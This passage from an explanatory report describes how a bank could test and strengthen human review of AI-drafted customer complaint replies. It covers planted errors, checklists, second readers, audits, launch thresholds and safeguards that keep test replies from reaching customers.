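In the bank's test, 10% of the replies were wrong, compared with 2% in normal work, and rarer errors are easier to miss. In the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the tendency to report that no target was present grew as the gap between the common and rare conditions widened. That effect averaged 1.80, and it would be about 0.43 larger at 2% than at 10% when each is compared with a task in which half the items contain a target. These figures come from image searches and don't translate directly into a detection rate. But if reviewers catch 60% of wrong replies in normal work, four a day will reach customers instead of 2.5.

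Testing reviewers on 60 planted errors at the natural rate would require 3,000 replies and 200 hours of review, so starting with a rate of 10% is faster. Reviewers who fail at that rate are unlikely to do better when errors are rarer, but the bank still needs to confirm a pass in normal work.

Every AI review system that Teo and colleagues tested also did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. The bank can make its planted errors more realistic by reusing the 20 errors that its experts found in real drafts and modelling the others on them.

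Reviewers who know they are taking a test may also read more carefully than usual. The Houston laboratory avoids this by mixing planted cases into normal work and disguising them. From November 2016 to the end of 2018, its fingerprint examiners completed 141 planted cases and recognised only four as tests. The bank cannot easily hide a test before launch, but it can hide one afterwards.

### Changing the review step

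The reviewers missed 13 omissions but only two wrong figures, so the most useful change is probably a checklist. For each type of complaint, a compliance expert lists what the reply must contain, and the reviewer marks each item as present or missing. Before reading the draft, the reviewer also lists the points in the customer's letter, because a standard checklist won't cover a second complaint specific to that customer.

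Fox and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach from tests of AI graders. The graders were barely better than chance at noticing omissions in clinical notes, and rewording their instructions did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the conversation and then checked the note for each one. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 37% of notes with an omission and 6% of complete notes. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. A form that requires an answer for every item may therefore work better than a list beside the draft. However, the AI still missed most omissions, and the researchers did not test whether people benefit in the same way.

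To help the reviewer catch wrong figures, the bank displays the relevant entry from the account record beside each figure in the draft. In Lijo's model, if the display halved the average time needed to find an error, the reviewer would catch about 94% of errors in the same four minutes, instead of 75%. Lijo did not test this on people. The display cannot reveal an omission, and it may mislead the reviewer if it shows the wrong entry.

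The bank adds a second reader for complaints that could involve a serious error, about 50 a day. The evidence for this measure is mixed and comes from image searches:

- *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.
- *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together did not help. The only success came from short periods with many targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms.
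- *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports on students who classified images of blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven people appeared to do slightly worse.

The bank therefore has the two readers work separately and lets either of them stop a reply, instead of relying on a vote.

Finally, reviewers need to be able to reject a reply without penalty. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct every error they flagged. The bank can pass rejected replies to another employee for rewriting and leave rejections out of productivity targets. Mondaq's commentary argues that reviewers need protection from incentives that reward speed or agreement, but it offers no measurements. The bank therefore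 has to test whether removing a penalty helps its own reviewers catch more errors.

### Retesting and deciding

The bank repeats the test with new errors, because reviewers may remember the old ones. It also schedules part of the test for the end of a busy day. Drug manufacturers test the people who inspect products by eye in a similar way. According to *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)*, these inspectors have to qualify on samples of known defects, under conditions that account for fatigue and limited time.

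| Measure | Threshold | First test | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | At least 48 of 60 | 45 | 54 |
| Planted omissions caught | At least 24 of 30 | 17 | 26 |
| Correct replies rejected | At most 27 of 540 | 16 | 24 |
| Average review time | At most 5 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

The review step now meets every threshold. At a detection rate of 90%, about one wrong reply a day would reach customers, though the true figure could be between about 0.5 and two. Because the bank made all the changes at once, it cannot tell which helped.

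The new process also needs nine reviewers instead of the current seven. At 4.8 minutes each, 500 replies take 40 hours to review, and the second readings take another four. Seven reviewers could handle only about 400 replies a day.

The bank then runs a short pilot to estimate how often serious errors would escape review, which the retest does not show. Experts audit a random sample of 300 approved replies before they go out and find no serious errors. From this sample, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, which at 500 replies a day could still mean up to about five serious errors a day.

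The bank has three options:

- Launch fully if the review step meets every threshold and the audit rules out a rate of serious errors that the bank considers unacceptable.
- Restrict the system to simpler complaints if it meets the thresholds but the evidence on serious errors is too weak.
- Stop if the review step still fails after the changes, or if adequate review takes as long as writing the replies.

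In this case, the bank should restrict the launch. It can use AI drafts for about 300 simple complaints a day, such as those about late cards, while employees continue to write replies about refunds and fraud. It can extend the system as audits provide more evidence.

### Measuring after launch

The bank then mixes ten planted errors a day into the reviewers' normal work, which adds about 48 minutes of reviewing. It also keeps the original drafts to see what reviewers changed, and has experts audit a random sample of sent replies. The audits are necessary because planted errors cover only the types of error that someone thought of. Buser and colleagues similarly warn that projected images cannot replace covert tests, partly because screeners who encounter threats only as projected images may assume a bag is safe when the system reports no test image.

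Planting errors may change reviewers' behaviour as well as measure it. *Managing Cognitive Bias* describes a field experiment in which 290 people labelled blood cell images online. Of the images to be labelled, 20% showed cancerous cells. Participants also received feedback on a set of images with known answers. When the share of cancerous cells in this feedback set rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. At the bank, ten planted errors among 300 replies raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 5%. If the bank later stops planting errors, its last measured detection rate may no longer apply.

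The bank decides in advance what would make it pause or change the process:

- If a serious error reaches a customer, it stops using AI drafts for that type of complaint and searches earlier replies for the same error.
- If reviewers catch fewer than 40 of the 50 errors planted in a week, a second person reads every reply until the bank finds the cause.
- If more drafts arrive than reviewers can check properly, the extra ones wait or employees write the replies themselves.
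- If the supplier changes the model, or the bank changes the instructions or adds a new type of complaint, the bank repeats the test before sending more replies.

If the true detection rate stays at 90%, reviewers fall below the limit of 40 by chance in about one week in 100. If the rate drops to 70%, the bank has about a 92% chance of noticing the drop in the first week.

### Cost, deception and planted errors that escape

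The most obvious objection is cost. The table gives a rough estimate of the hours the bank spends before launch.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Compare 1,000 drafts with the files, at 6 minutes each | 100 |
| Prepare 120 planted errors, at 15 minutes each | 30 |
| Review 600 replies in each of the two tests | 88 |
| Audit 300 approved replies, at 6 minutes each | 30 |
| Total | 248 |

The restricted system saves 7.2 minutes on each of 300 replies a day, or 36 hours in total. It would therefore recover this time in about seven working days. The estimate leaves out the second readings and the cost of changing the software. The Houston laboratory introduced planted cases in six fields without a substantial budget increase, but it has a separate quality division, which many smaller laboratories lack.

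A small organisation can still learn from a smaller test. If its reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, it can be 95% confident that they catch more than about 86% of errors of that kind. If they catch only ten, the review step needs work.

Employees may resent being tested with fake cases. In Houston, managers explained the programme before it began and treated mistakes on planted cases like any other quality problem. The laboratory's director gave a $10 gift card to anyone who correctly identified a planted case and collected a dollar from anyone who guessed wrong. The article reports little or no resistance from the analysts. The guesses also helped the laboratory make its tests more realistic. For example, analysts noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the staff who prepared them began writing with their other hand.

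The bank can likewise tell reviewers that it plants errors without telling them when. An opinion article by a KPMG partner in Business Today recommends using measurements of reviewers' work to support and train them rather than to punish them. This also makes statistical sense, because collecting 100 results for each reviewer would take several months.

The most serious risk is that someone mistakes a planted error for a real case. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport noticed what looked like an explosive. It was a projected test image, but the software failed to display the message that normally identifies a test (Schneier 2006, *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*). Staff searched the bags and found nothing. AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* reports that officials closed the checkpoints for two hours and that the incident affected at least 120 flights.

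At the bank, the greater danger is that a reviewer misses a planted error and the reply goes to a customer. The bank should therefore plant errors only in replies to invented customers, whose accounts have no working address. The sending system should also block these replies automatically, so safety does not depend on the reviewer or on a message appearing in time. Before planting errors in live work, the bank should test the block by approving a batch of test replies and confirming that none leaves the system.
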